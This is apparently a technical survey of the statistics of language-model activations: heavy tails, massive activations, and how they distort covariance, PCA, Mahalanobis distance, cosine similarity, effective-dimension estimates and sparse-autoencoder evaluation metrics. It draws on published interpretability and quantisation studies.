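Elhage and colleagues ran the best-known test on a 200-million-parameter transformer. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had values above 6 in magnitude. The kurtosis across each token's coordinates, averaged over tokens, was far above 3. After they applied one fixed random rotation to all the activations, this average was almost exactly 3.

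It is tempting to conclude that the activations are Gaussian apart from a few odd coordinates. But the second result would hold for practically any activations. Suppose a token's activation $x$ is zero except in one of its $D=1{,}280$ coordinates. The kurtosis across its coordinates is then about 1,278. A random rotation $R$ turns $x$ into a random point on a sphere of the same radius, which spreads the one large value over all the coordinates. For $y=Rx$, leaving out the tiny correction for the mean, the expected kurtosis is

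$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\frac1D\sum_j y_j^4}{\big(\frac1D\sum_j y_j^2\big)^2}\right]=\frac{3D}{D+2}\approx 2.995$$

The formula doesn't depend on $x$, so a dataset of one vector repeated a million times would pass too, although it has no spread. The informative result is the high kurtosis before the rotation, which shows that the model's own coordinates are special. Elhage and colleagues designed the test to show this, and they point out that a kurtosis of 3 would not prove that the coordinates aren't special.

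They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models predicted text as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model where all layers shared one rotation, the tails were about as heavy as the baseline's once the activations were rotated back into the layers' own coordinates. The choice of coordinates alone can therefore make the same activations look Gaussian or heavy-tailed.

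Rotations have the same effect in newer models. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measured the *crest factor* of the inputs to linear layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models. The crest factor is the largest magnitude among a vector's entries divided by their root mean square. It was between 7 and 47 without rotation and between 3.5 and 3.9 after a full rotation. Gaussian vectors of similar width would have crest factors of roughly 3.6 to 4.

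One exception was a Qwen3-4B input with 9,728 coordinates, rotated in 19 separate blocks of 512. Its crest factor stayed at 7.0 because each large value could spread only within its own block.

### Why random directions look Gaussian

The rotation test treats each token separately. One could instead project the activations of many tokens onto one random direction and plot the results, which depend on how activations vary between tokens. But these projections also tend to look Gaussian even when the activations are not.

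Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, explain why. Take a fixed vector $x$ with $D$ coordinates and a direction $\theta$ whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. The projection is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so over the random choice of $\theta$ it is exactly Gaussian:

$$\frac{\theta^\top x}{\sqrt D}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{D}\right)$$

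Only the length of $x$ matters, so the distribution of a whole dataset's projections, averaged over all directions, is a mixture of Gaussians centred on zero. Each data point contributes one Gaussian, with standard deviation $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt D$. Under the theorem, almost every individual direction gives nearly this average distribution, provided that $D$ is large and no direction has far more variance than the rest. If all the data points have similar lengths, the mixture is close to a single Gaussian.

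Their most striking example is a simplex, the high-dimensional version of a triangle. In 1,000 dimensions it has 1,001 corners, all equally far from the centre. Data that sit only on these corners are very far from a smooth Gaussian cloud. Yet when Dasgupta and colleagues plotted a random two-dimensional projection of the corners next to 1,001 Gaussian points, the two plots were hard to tell apart.

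Random projections become Gaussian in high dimensions when the length of a data point and the inner product of two independent data points both hardly vary. *Random projections beyond zero overlap* (2023) proves a converse, that if the projections are Gaussian, both conditions must hold. A random projection that looks Gaussian is therefore evidence that these lengths and inner products hardly vary, but it is evidence of little else about the joint distribution.

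Some structure survives random projection. Two well-separated clusters usually remain apart. A few tokens with massive activations would also stay apart from the rest, since they violate the condition on variance. The data can also look quite different along directions chosen for a reason. Dasgupta and colleagues projected images of handwritten ones, word counts from news articles and speech recordings onto random planes, and the results mostly looked like the Gaussian mixtures the theorem predicts. The top principal components of the same data were visibly non-Gaussian. Interpretability researchers look for directions that represent concepts, and random directions are a poor guide to those.

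### Which curves fit the histograms?

The description "nearly Gaussian with outliers" dates from 2023 and is based on histograms that pool every coordinate and token in a layer of GPT-2. Later work fitted a range of curves to each layer of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, using short texts about ten subjects in twelve styles. For Pythia, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fit best in 85% of cases. A Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get heavier as its *degrees of freedom* decrease, fit best in another 7.4%, with 2 to 3.7 degrees of freedom. For GPT-2, logistic-type curves fit best in about 42% of cases and the Student-t in 37%.

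These curves look similar on a plot but have very different tails. The table compares them at the same standard deviation, except that the kurtosis needs no such matching:

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Values more than 5 standard deviations out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Logistic | 1.2 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | 1 in 310 |

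The cumulative curves of a Gaussian and a logistic distribution with equal variance never differ by more than about two percentage points. "Nearly Gaussian" therefore describes the bulk of GPT-2's activations fairly well but describes the tails poorly, and the tails matter most for covariances and anomaly scores. The fits also showed small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one. The last layer of Pythia-160M had two almost symmetrical peaks, which no single-peaked curve can describe.

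Quantisation researchers also fit distributions to activations, because the best number format depends on how values are distributed. *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted Gaussian and Student-t curves to the activations of 30 networks. The average degrees of freedom ranged from 1.67 in Mistral-7B to 12.02 in an image classifier, with 2.98 in LLaMA2-7B. The paper treats a distribution with more than about 10 degrees of freedom as practically Gaussian. Below 2, a Student-t distribution has infinite variance, so the Mistral figure, if taken literally, would mean there is no true covariance to estimate. The networks were given randomly generated inputs, so the results show that heavy tails can occur in many networks, but are weaker evidence of how heavy the tails are on ordinary text.

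The shape of the distribution also depends on where in a layer the activations are measured. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) compares histograms from three depths of Llama-3-8B. The inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks were roughly Gaussian, while the values inside the blocks looked more like a Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak and heavier tails. *Expected Attention* (2025) also reports roughly Gaussian block inputs in other models, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.

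The multiplication inside a gated feed-forward block is one simple source of such tails. The product of two independent Gaussians has a kurtosis of 9, higher than the Laplace value of 6. In a real block, the two multiplied values are neither independent nor exactly Gaussian, so this explains only the general shape. Still, because of the multiplication, a finding about a block's input can't be assumed to hold for its hidden values.

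Formal tests of normality are of limited use because, with enough data, they reject a Gaussian for deviations too small to matter, and the p-value doesn't measure the size of a deviation. Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, excluded the first eight tokens of each text and reported that 27 of 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B failed such a test. The paper also lists six layers that passed, so its counts add up to one more layer than the model has. Its finding that one failing layer had two peaks is more useful than the count.

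### How mixed scales produce heavy tails

Pooling can create a heavy tail that no single coordinate has. Suppose each value is $x=s\,z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian and $s$ is an independent scale that varies from value to value. The distribution of $x$ is a *scale mixture* of Gaussians. Since $\mathbb E[z^2]=1$ and $\mathbb E[z^4]=3$, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[x^4]}{\mathbb E[x^2]^2}=\frac{3\,\mathbb E[s^4]}{\mathbb E[s^2]^2}=3\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s^2)}{\mathbb E[s^2]^2}\right)$$

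When values are drawn from Gaussians with the same mean, their overall kurtosis is 3 if the standard deviation $s$ is constant and larger if it varies. For example, if 90% of values have a standard deviation of 1 and 10% have a standard deviation of 5, the kurtosis is 16.5, although every value came from a Gaussian. The Student-t and logistic distributions are also mixtures of this kind, each with its own distribution of $s$, so variation in scale could explain why either one fits well.

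The GPT-2 and Pythia fits pooled all coordinates, so they cannot show where the variation in scale comes from. The coordinates may just differ in variance. The activations could then be jointly Gaussian, and whitening would remove the apparent heavy tail.

Another possibility is that whole tokens differ in scale. Write the activation as

$$x=\mu+r\,\Sigma^{1/2}z$$

where $z$ is now a vector of independent standard Gaussians and the positive number $r$ varies between tokens. Such a distribution is *elliptical*: the surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, as for a Gaussian, but the tails can be heavier. Along any direction $u$, the deviation from the mean is $r$ times a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$. The kurtosis is therefore the same in every direction, namely $3\,\mathbb E[r^4]/\mathbb E[r^2]^2$. Whitening equalises the variances but leaves $r$ in place, so the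 tails remain.

Heavy tails can also occur in only some directions, for instance where a concept is absent from most tokens and strongly present in a few. Suppose that whitened activations consist of $D$ independent components and that component $j$ has excess kurtosis $\gamma_j$. Along a unit direction $u$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\gamma(u)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}u_j^4\,\gamma_j$$

Along component $j$, the excess kurtosis is $\gamma_j$. A random direction mixes all $D$ components and has an expected excess kurtosis of $3\bar\gamma/(D+2)$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average of the $\gamma_j$. If there are 1,000 components, each with an excess kurtosis of 100, the expected excess kurtosis along a random direction is only about 0.3. In an elliptical distribution with an excess kurtosis of 100, it would be 100 along every direction.

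All three structures can give a heavy-tailed histogram when an analyst pools the values, but they behave differently along single directions:

| Structure | Random direction, across tokens | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly Gaussian, unequal variances | Gaussian | Gaussian in every direction |
| Elliptical, scale varies by token | Heavy-tailed | Equally heavy-tailed in every direction |
| Independent components, some heavy-tailed | Nearly Gaussian in high dimensions | Heavy-tailed in particular directions |

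An analyst could distinguish them by whitening the activations, then comparing kurtosis across tokens along random directions with that along chosen ones. None of the fits above includes this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that tokens differ in scale. *RobuQ* (2025) studies diffusion transformers, which generate images, and finds that tokens within a layer have distributions of the same shape but different means and variances. After a rotation, each token's values are close to Gaussian, so pooling tokens with different variances gives a scale mixture. Müller and Hein found heavy-tailed feature lengths in an image classifier, which also suggests that $r$ varies. In language models, normalisation gives every token the same length before the learned gains apply. This would remove most of the variation in $r$ and may be why block inputs look more Gaussian than the raw residual stream.

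If $D$-dimensional data are jointly Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. In principle, one can therefore test the joint distribution directly by plotting the sorted distances against chi-squared quantiles and checking whether the points lie on a straight line. *Semantic Volume* (2025) applies this check to text embeddings after PCA and counts an $R^2$ above 0.8 as strongly Gaussian. 90.5% of the query embeddings and 71.4% of the response embeddings passed. The threshold is lenient, because two sorted lists can reach 0.8 while their largest values disagree badly. The result also doesn't carry over to a full residual stream, because PCA had already reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions.

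### Do residual connections cause the heavy tails?

Architecture also affects tail shape. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer language models with and without residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Without these connections, each block's output replaces the previous activations, so there is no running sum to form a residual stream.

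In the standard model trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, excess kurtosis rose throughout training. KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices instead of individual weights, slowed the rise but left the tails heavy. In the residual-free model trained with KL Shampoo, excess kurtosis stayed near zero and ended at 0.259 in layer 16.

Their explanation compares two ways of updating a coordinate. Let $x$ have $d$ independent coordinates with excess kurtosis $\gamma_x$, let $\phi$ be a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and let $W$ be a dense matrix. For a residual-free update they assume that $W$ is orthogonal. Under these simplified conditions, they derive

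$$y=W\phi(x):\quad \gamma_y=O\!\left(\frac{\gamma_x}{d}\right)\qquad\qquad y=x+W\phi(x):\quad \gamma_y=O\!\left(\gamma_x+\frac1d\right)$$

In the first case, each new coordinate is a sum of many small contributions, so the central limit theorem makes it closer to Gaussian. In the second, the old coordinate passes through intact. If it has an excess kurtosis of 100 and the block adds an independent Gaussian of equal variance, the sum still has an excess kurtosis of 25. Spreading the same values evenly over 1,000 coordinates would instead reduce it to about 0.1.

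Even without residual connections, the mixing works only while $W$ stays close to orthogonal. Ji and colleagues show that an Adam-like update can disturb this orthogonality much faster than an update that treats the matrix as a whole. For a small learning rate $\eta$, their bounds on the disturbance after one step are of order $\eta\sqrt d$ for the Adam-like update and $\eta$ for the other. They therefore combined orthogonal initial weights with the KL Shampoo optimizer, and adjusted the sharpness of attention with depth to keep training stable.

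The resulting model was slightly less accurate, averaging 43.5% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 45.2% for the standard architecture with the same optimiser. It also trained more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second, compared with 4.77 for the standard model with AdamW. But when Ji and colleagues stored weights and activations in 8 bits, its average fell only to 42.9%, while the average for the standard model with KL Shampoo fell to 40.2%.

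For interpretability, the near-Gaussian histogram has the same weakness as the rotation test. If $W$ is orthogonal and $w_i$ is its $i$th column, then

$$w_i^\top y=\phi(x_i)$$

Projecting the new activations onto $w_i$ thus recovers the old coordinate after the nonlinear function, with whatever tail it had. The heavy-tailed directions are still there after dense mixing, but a histogram of coordinates no longer shows them. The experiment is good evidence that residual connections help preserve heavy tails in the coordinates a model uses, but it doesn't establish that activations in models without residual connections are jointly Gaussian.

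Other changes to training also reduce kurtosis. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that the FOG-max architecture kept kurtosis orders of magnitude below a Llama baseline's over 420 billion training tokens. That paper defines kurtosis without subtracting the mean, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Ji and colleagues. The OrthoAdam models of Kaul and colleagues kept their residual connections and still had near-Gaussian kurtosis, but only across each token's coordinates. This can happen when activations are not concentrated in particular coordinates, even if their lengths vary widely from token to token.

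## What do outliers do to means, covariances and principal components?

Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. On a share $p$ of tokens, the first coordinate is 1,000 instead. This is a simplified massive activation. If every text contains one such token, $p$ is 1% for texts of 100 tokens and 0.1% for texts of 1,000 tokens.

The mean and variance of the first coordinate are then

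$$\mu_1=1000\,p,\qquad \sigma_1^2=(1-p)(1+10^6p)$$

The coordinates remain uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is diagonal and its entries are the variances along the principal components.

| Quantity | No outliers | $p=0.1\%$ | $p=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of first coordinate | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Variance of first coordinate | 1 | 1,000 | 9,901 |
| Largest component's share of variance | 0.1% | 50% | 91% |
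| Components needed for 50% of variance | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Components needed for 90% of variance | 900 | 801 | 1 |
| First coordinate's entry in the inverse covariance | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance of a token with the value 1,000 | 1,000,999 | 1,997 | 1,098 |

At $p=1\%$, the mean lies ten ordinary standard deviations from where almost all the tokens are. Equal shifts cancel in a difference of two means, but the shifts may differ. Suppose a concept raises nine of the other coordinates by 1 each, so the true difference has length 3. A researcher averages over all tokens, using 50-token texts with the concept and 100-token texts without it. The shares of outlier tokens are 2% and 1%, which adds a spurious difference of 10 in the first coordinate. The resulting vector has a cosine of 0.29 with the true direction. Averaging over each text's last token would avoid the problem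 if that token is ordinary.

The principal components change even more easily. Without outliers, all directions have the same variance and PC1 is arbitrary. A single outlier among 10,000 tokens raises the first coordinate's variance to 101, which makes it PC1. As outliers become more frequent, the number of components needed for 90% of the variance falls from 801 at $p=0.1\%$ to 403 at 0.5%, 9 at 0.9% and 1 at 1%. The other 999 coordinates are the same in all these cases, but an analyst who kept just enough components for 90% of the variance would discard all of them at 1%.

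### Mahalanobis distance and the inverse covariance

The inverse covariance divides each coordinate by its variance, so it gives the first coordinate almost no weight. A concept that moves that coordinate by 3 on an ordinary token adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance under the clean covariance, but only 0.0009 under the covariance with 1% outliers. A linear discriminant would nearly ignore the coordinate for the same reason.

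The outliers also become hard to detect. Along the first coordinate, an outlier token contributes

$$\frac{(1000-\mu_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{(1-p)\,10^6}{1+10^6p}<\frac{1-p}{p}$$

to its own squared distance. With $p=1\%$, this can never exceed 99, even if the value is a million instead of 1,000. The other coordinates contribute about 999, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the outlier token is only about two standard deviations above average. Statisticians call this *masking*: the outliers inflate the variance that the distance uses to judge them.

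Massive activations in real models often occupy several coordinates at once, which also creates correlations. Suppose a second coordinate takes the value −600 on the same 1% of tokens. Its correlation with the first is −0.9998, even though the two are independent on the other 99%. The covariance between them almost entirely reflects the difference between the outlier tokens and the rest.

If whole tokens differ in scale, the distortion affects every direction. Müller and Hein tested this in their image classifiers by rescaling the feature vectors of unfamiliar images. Lengthening the vectors made the Mahalanobis detector better at flagging the images, and shortening them made it worse. Single-colour images looked nothing like the familiar photographs, but they often escaped detection because they produced small activations.

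### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In the example, two ordinary tokens usually have a cosine within 0.03 of 0, while two outlier tokens have a cosine of 0.999 regardless of their other coordinates. At $p=1\%$, only one random pair in 10,000 consists of two outlier tokens, so these pairs barely change the average cosine. Subtracting the mean makes the problem worse in this example, because it leaves nearly every ordinary token with about −10 in the first coordinate and raises their average cosine to 0.09.

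A constant offset, by contrast, raises cosine similarity without affecting PCA. If the first coordinate were exactly 100 on every token, the average cosine would be 0.91, but the coordinate would have no variance. Subtracting the mean would completely remove the offset's effect on the cosine.

Researchers observed these effects in language models before the term "massive activation" existed. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 coordinates. Earlier work had found that the activations of any two tokens in the later layers had high cosine similarity, and had concluded that the activations occupied a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 random pairs of tokens to split the average cosine similarity into one contribution per coordinate. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for over 99%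 of the total. In the final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A coordinate with a large average could still be harmless if it were constant, because it would raise all the cosine similarities together and barely change which pairs are more alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant coordinates and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained. Removing one coordinate reduced this share to 3% in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2's final layer, it was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. For the older Word2Vec embeddings, it stayed at 99% or more after removing up to three. Cosine similarities in the late transformer layers thus depended mostly on a few coordinates, which Timkey and van Schijndel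 called *rogue dimensions*.

The rogue dimensions took distinctive values at the first token and at full stops. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero hardly changed the models' predictions. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation made cosine similarities agree better with human judgements of word similarity in almost all layers. The later layers then did about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent loss of word meaning came largely from the similarity measure. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

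In the 1,000-coordinate example with $p=1\%$, the first coordinate's standard deviation is about 100, so dividing by it shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation to about 0.01. Any concept that this coordinate encodes on ordinary tokens then contributes almost nothing to the cosine similarity. Whitening with the same covariance would have the same effect.

### Sampling error under heavy tails

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the true mean and covariance. In practice, the analyst must estimate them from a sample, and heavy tails make this harder even without gross outliers. *Tyler's and Maronna's M-estimators* (Romanov, Kur and Nadler, 2022) points out that the ordinary sample covariance is fairly accurate if samples far outnumber dimensions and the data have neither heavy tails nor outliers.

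For a single coordinate, the sample variance $s^2$ is essentially the average of $(x-\mu)^2$ over $n$ tokens. Each term has variance $\mathbb E[(x-\mu)^4]-\sigma^4$, which equals $(\kappa-1)\sigma^4$ by the definition of the kurtosis $\kappa$. If the tokens are independent,

$$\operatorname{Var}(s^2)\approx\frac{(\kappa-1)\,\sigma^4}{n},\qquad \text{relative error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}}$$

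With 10,000 tokens, the relative error of the estimated variance is 1.4% for Gaussian activations and 10% for activations with a kurtosis of 103. Reducing the 10% error to 1.4% would take 510,000 tokens.

In the outlier example, the extra error comes from chance variation in the number of outliers sampled. At $p=1\%$, the first coordinate has a kurtosis of about 98. A sample of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 outliers, give or take 10, and nearly all the variance comes from them, so the estimated variance also fluctuates by about 10%. At $p=0.1\%$, the sample contains about 10 outliers, give or take 3, and the error is about 32%.

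A full covariance matrix also has entries for every pair of coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated but whole tokens differ in scale, so that every direction has the same kurtosis $\kappa$. The error of an off-diagonal entry, relative to the variances, is then $\sqrt{\kappa/(3n)}$. With a kurtosis of 103, these entries are as noisy with 10,000 tokens as they would be with 291 Gaussian tokens, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in the example. Tokens from the same text also resemble one another, so real errors are likely larger than these formulas suggest.

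The rule fails for a Student-t distribution with $\nu\le4$ degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, the density is approximately proportional to $|x|^{-(\nu+1)}$. The fourth moment is the integral of $x^4$ times the density, which is infinite when $\nu\le4$. The formula then gives an infinite error for every sample size, even though for $2<\nu\le4$ the true variance is finite and the sample variance converges to it.

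The sample variance converges slowly, however. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes eight times as many tokens instead of four. The largest of 10,000 values is typically about 16 standard deviations from the mean and contributes 2.6% of the sample variance, compared with 0.15% for a Gaussian. With two or fewer degrees of freedom, the true variance is infinite and the sample variance tends to keep growing as tokens are added.

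These cases matter because some of the Student-t curves that Dotzel and colleagues fitted to language models fall in this range. We can't detect the problem directly from a sample, because sample kurtosis is always finite and cannot exceed about $n$. It is more useful to check whether the kurtosis keeps rising as the sample grows, and whether covariances from separate halves of the texts agree.

### How many dimensions do real activations use?

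The number of principal components needed for a fixed share of the variance is one measure of *effective dimension*. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed it for a range of language models. They also trained linear probes to predict each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. The table gives some of their results for English:

| Model | Coordinates | Components for 90%, first layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Inflection accuracy, middle layer |
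|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 | 95.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 | 97.4% |

The middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia appear to have collapsed to a single dimension. Li and Subramani found that the collapse coincided with very large activations. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama.

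A single long vector is enough to produce such a collapse. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this for the matrix $X$ whose rows are the activations of one text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies $\sigma_1^2\ge\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ for any unit vector $v$. Choosing $v$ along $x_0$ gives

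$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,\qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\ge\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},\qquad c=\frac{M}{R}$$

where $\alpha$ is the average squared cosine between $x_0$ and the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths. For a 100-token text in the example, $c$ is about 10 and the bound is 91%. This calculation does not subtract the mean, so a constant offset would count towards the dominant direction too.

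They then removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token in Llama-3-8B, which prevented that token's massive activation. An entropy measure of how evenly the singular values are spread stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. This shows that the massive activation causes the measured collapse. But the intervention also eliminated the attention sinks, so the other tokens' activations may have changed.

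Delisle and Tan provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only which tokens entered the PCA. Dropping the first token of each text reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed above 99% because later tokens had massive activations too. A cutoff on vector length can exclude such tokens. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of activations longer than five times the median length reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median gave the same result, so the long vectors were clearly separate from the rest.

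The choice of tokens probably also explains much of the contrast in the table. Li and Subramani included only nouns, verbs and adjectives, which excluded Llama's special start token, the token that carries its massive activation. GPT-2 has no such token by default, and an ordinary first word can carry the massive activation instead. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its start token, PC1 explained 98% of the variance, and it still explained 91% after they dropped the first position. The same model can therefore appear to need either one component or 2,000, depending on which tokens are included.

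PC1's share of the variance also depends on text length. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 88% of the variance with 128-token texts, 67% with 512-token texts and 33% with 2,049-token texts. The ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5, close to the fourfold drops expected if each text had a fixed number of massive activations. A comparison of effective dimension between models is hard to interpret unless it uses texts of the same length and includes the same tokens.

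### What does a low effective dimension say about concepts?

The collapse doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost. One singular value can dominate simply because the other tokens' activation vectors are short compared with the first token's. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that the middle layers compress the text into a few dominant directions that keep its high-level context and discard redundant detail. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since it would hold even if the other tokens kept all their information.

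Inflection shows that a layer can encode several concepts even when one component holds most of its variance. The probes distinguished eight inflection categories with 96% to 97% accuracy in layers where one component held at least 90% of the variance. They did no better in Llama, which needed 2,051 components to reach that share. The probes predicted the word itself less accurately in deeper layers, but this also happened in a model whose variance stayed spread over many components. Accuracy fell from 84% in GPT-2 Small's first layer to 67% in the middle, and from 86% to 67% in BERT-Base, which still needed 451 components there.

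Delisle and Tan tested the dominant direction separately. They trained probes on four tasks involving sentiment, news topics and emotions, averaging the activations over each text. This is their mean accuracy:

| Model | Full activation | Without PC1 | PC1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |

Random guessing would average about 35% if the classes were equally common. So more than 99% of the variance in Qwen was almost useless for these tasks, and the remaining fraction of a percent was sufficient.

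PC1 does carry information, though. In Llama, removing it reduced the $R^2$ of a linear prediction of token position from 0.95 to 0.74. For *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected the next token is, $R^2$ fell from 0.55 to 0.19. Much of this drop may reflect the difference between the first token and all the others, which is a real property of the text but rarely the concept a researcher is looking for.

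It is less clear whether compression makes concepts harder to steer. Li and Subramani report weaker steering in compressed layers in their abstract, but in their detailed results, adding inflection vectors changed the probe's prediction 98% to 100% of the time at all depths in most models. The notable exception, DeBERTa-v3-Large, had no such compression. These tests also measured only the probe's response, so they don't show whether the model's output would change.

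The models' outputs depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the overall average, the loss on next-token prediction rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they used the average for each token's position instead, Llama's loss stayed at 2.60, much as setting LLaMA2's massive activations to their averages had little effect on that model. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, probably because its massive activations also occur at later positions that vary from text to text.

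## How do massive activations mislead the evaluation of sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally has to reconstruct PC1, which makes up nearly all of the variance in many middle layers. Delisle and Tan found that this distorts two common ways of judging an SAE. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can look excellent even if the SAE misses a third of the variance outside PC1. And when researchers rank features by how much the model's predictions depend on them, most of the top features can be ones that a second training run would not find.

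They trained SAEs on ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. The SAEs learned to reconstruct the residual stream at a middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions, and TopK limited it to at most 64 active features per token. For most models, they trained five SAEs that differed only in random seed.

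### How a low FVU can hide a large error

Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the reconstruction error for one token. Its part along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest, so the squared lengths add up:

$$\lVert e\rVert^2=(v_1^\top e)^2+\lVert P_\perp e\rVert^2$$

Now average over tokens and divide by the total variance. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of that variance, then

$$\text{FVU}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

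where $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the squared error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible and leaves

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

The measured ratios agreed with this formula to within 0.2%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 held 99.888% of the variance, so the formula gives a factor of about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the variance, leaving an FVU of 0.037%. Multiplying 0.037% by 890 gives 33%, the share of content variance that the SAE missed.

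| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of the nine models in this comparison, Qwen had the lowest FVU and the highest content FVU. Its SAE had still learned something about the content. On training data it left 32% of the content variance unexplained, while PCA left 47% even with the best 64 components chosen for each token.

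The factor $1/(1-w_1)$ depends on the activations, not on the SAE, so FVU correctly ranks two SAEs that both reconstruct PC1 well if they are compared on the same layer and tokens. It becomes misleading when the model, layer or texts differ. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of two lengths. Its FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token texts to 11.9% on 2,049-token texts, where massive activations are rarer, while its content FVU fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. Content FVU has a similar but smaller weakness. It also weights directions by their variance, so a large second component could hide errors in the others.

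### Published dictionaries and norm filtering

Developers of published SAEs often remove or shrink outliers before training. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B without the activations of the start and end tokens. Since that model's massive activations occur mainly at the start token, this removes most of them. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) instead dropped activations with extremely large norms (vector lengths), which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occurred especially at the first token. The report does not give the cutoff.

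Delisle and Tan compared the FVU and content FVU of several such collections on Wikipedia text:

| Dictionaries | Model | Median ratio of content FVU to FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 99 |

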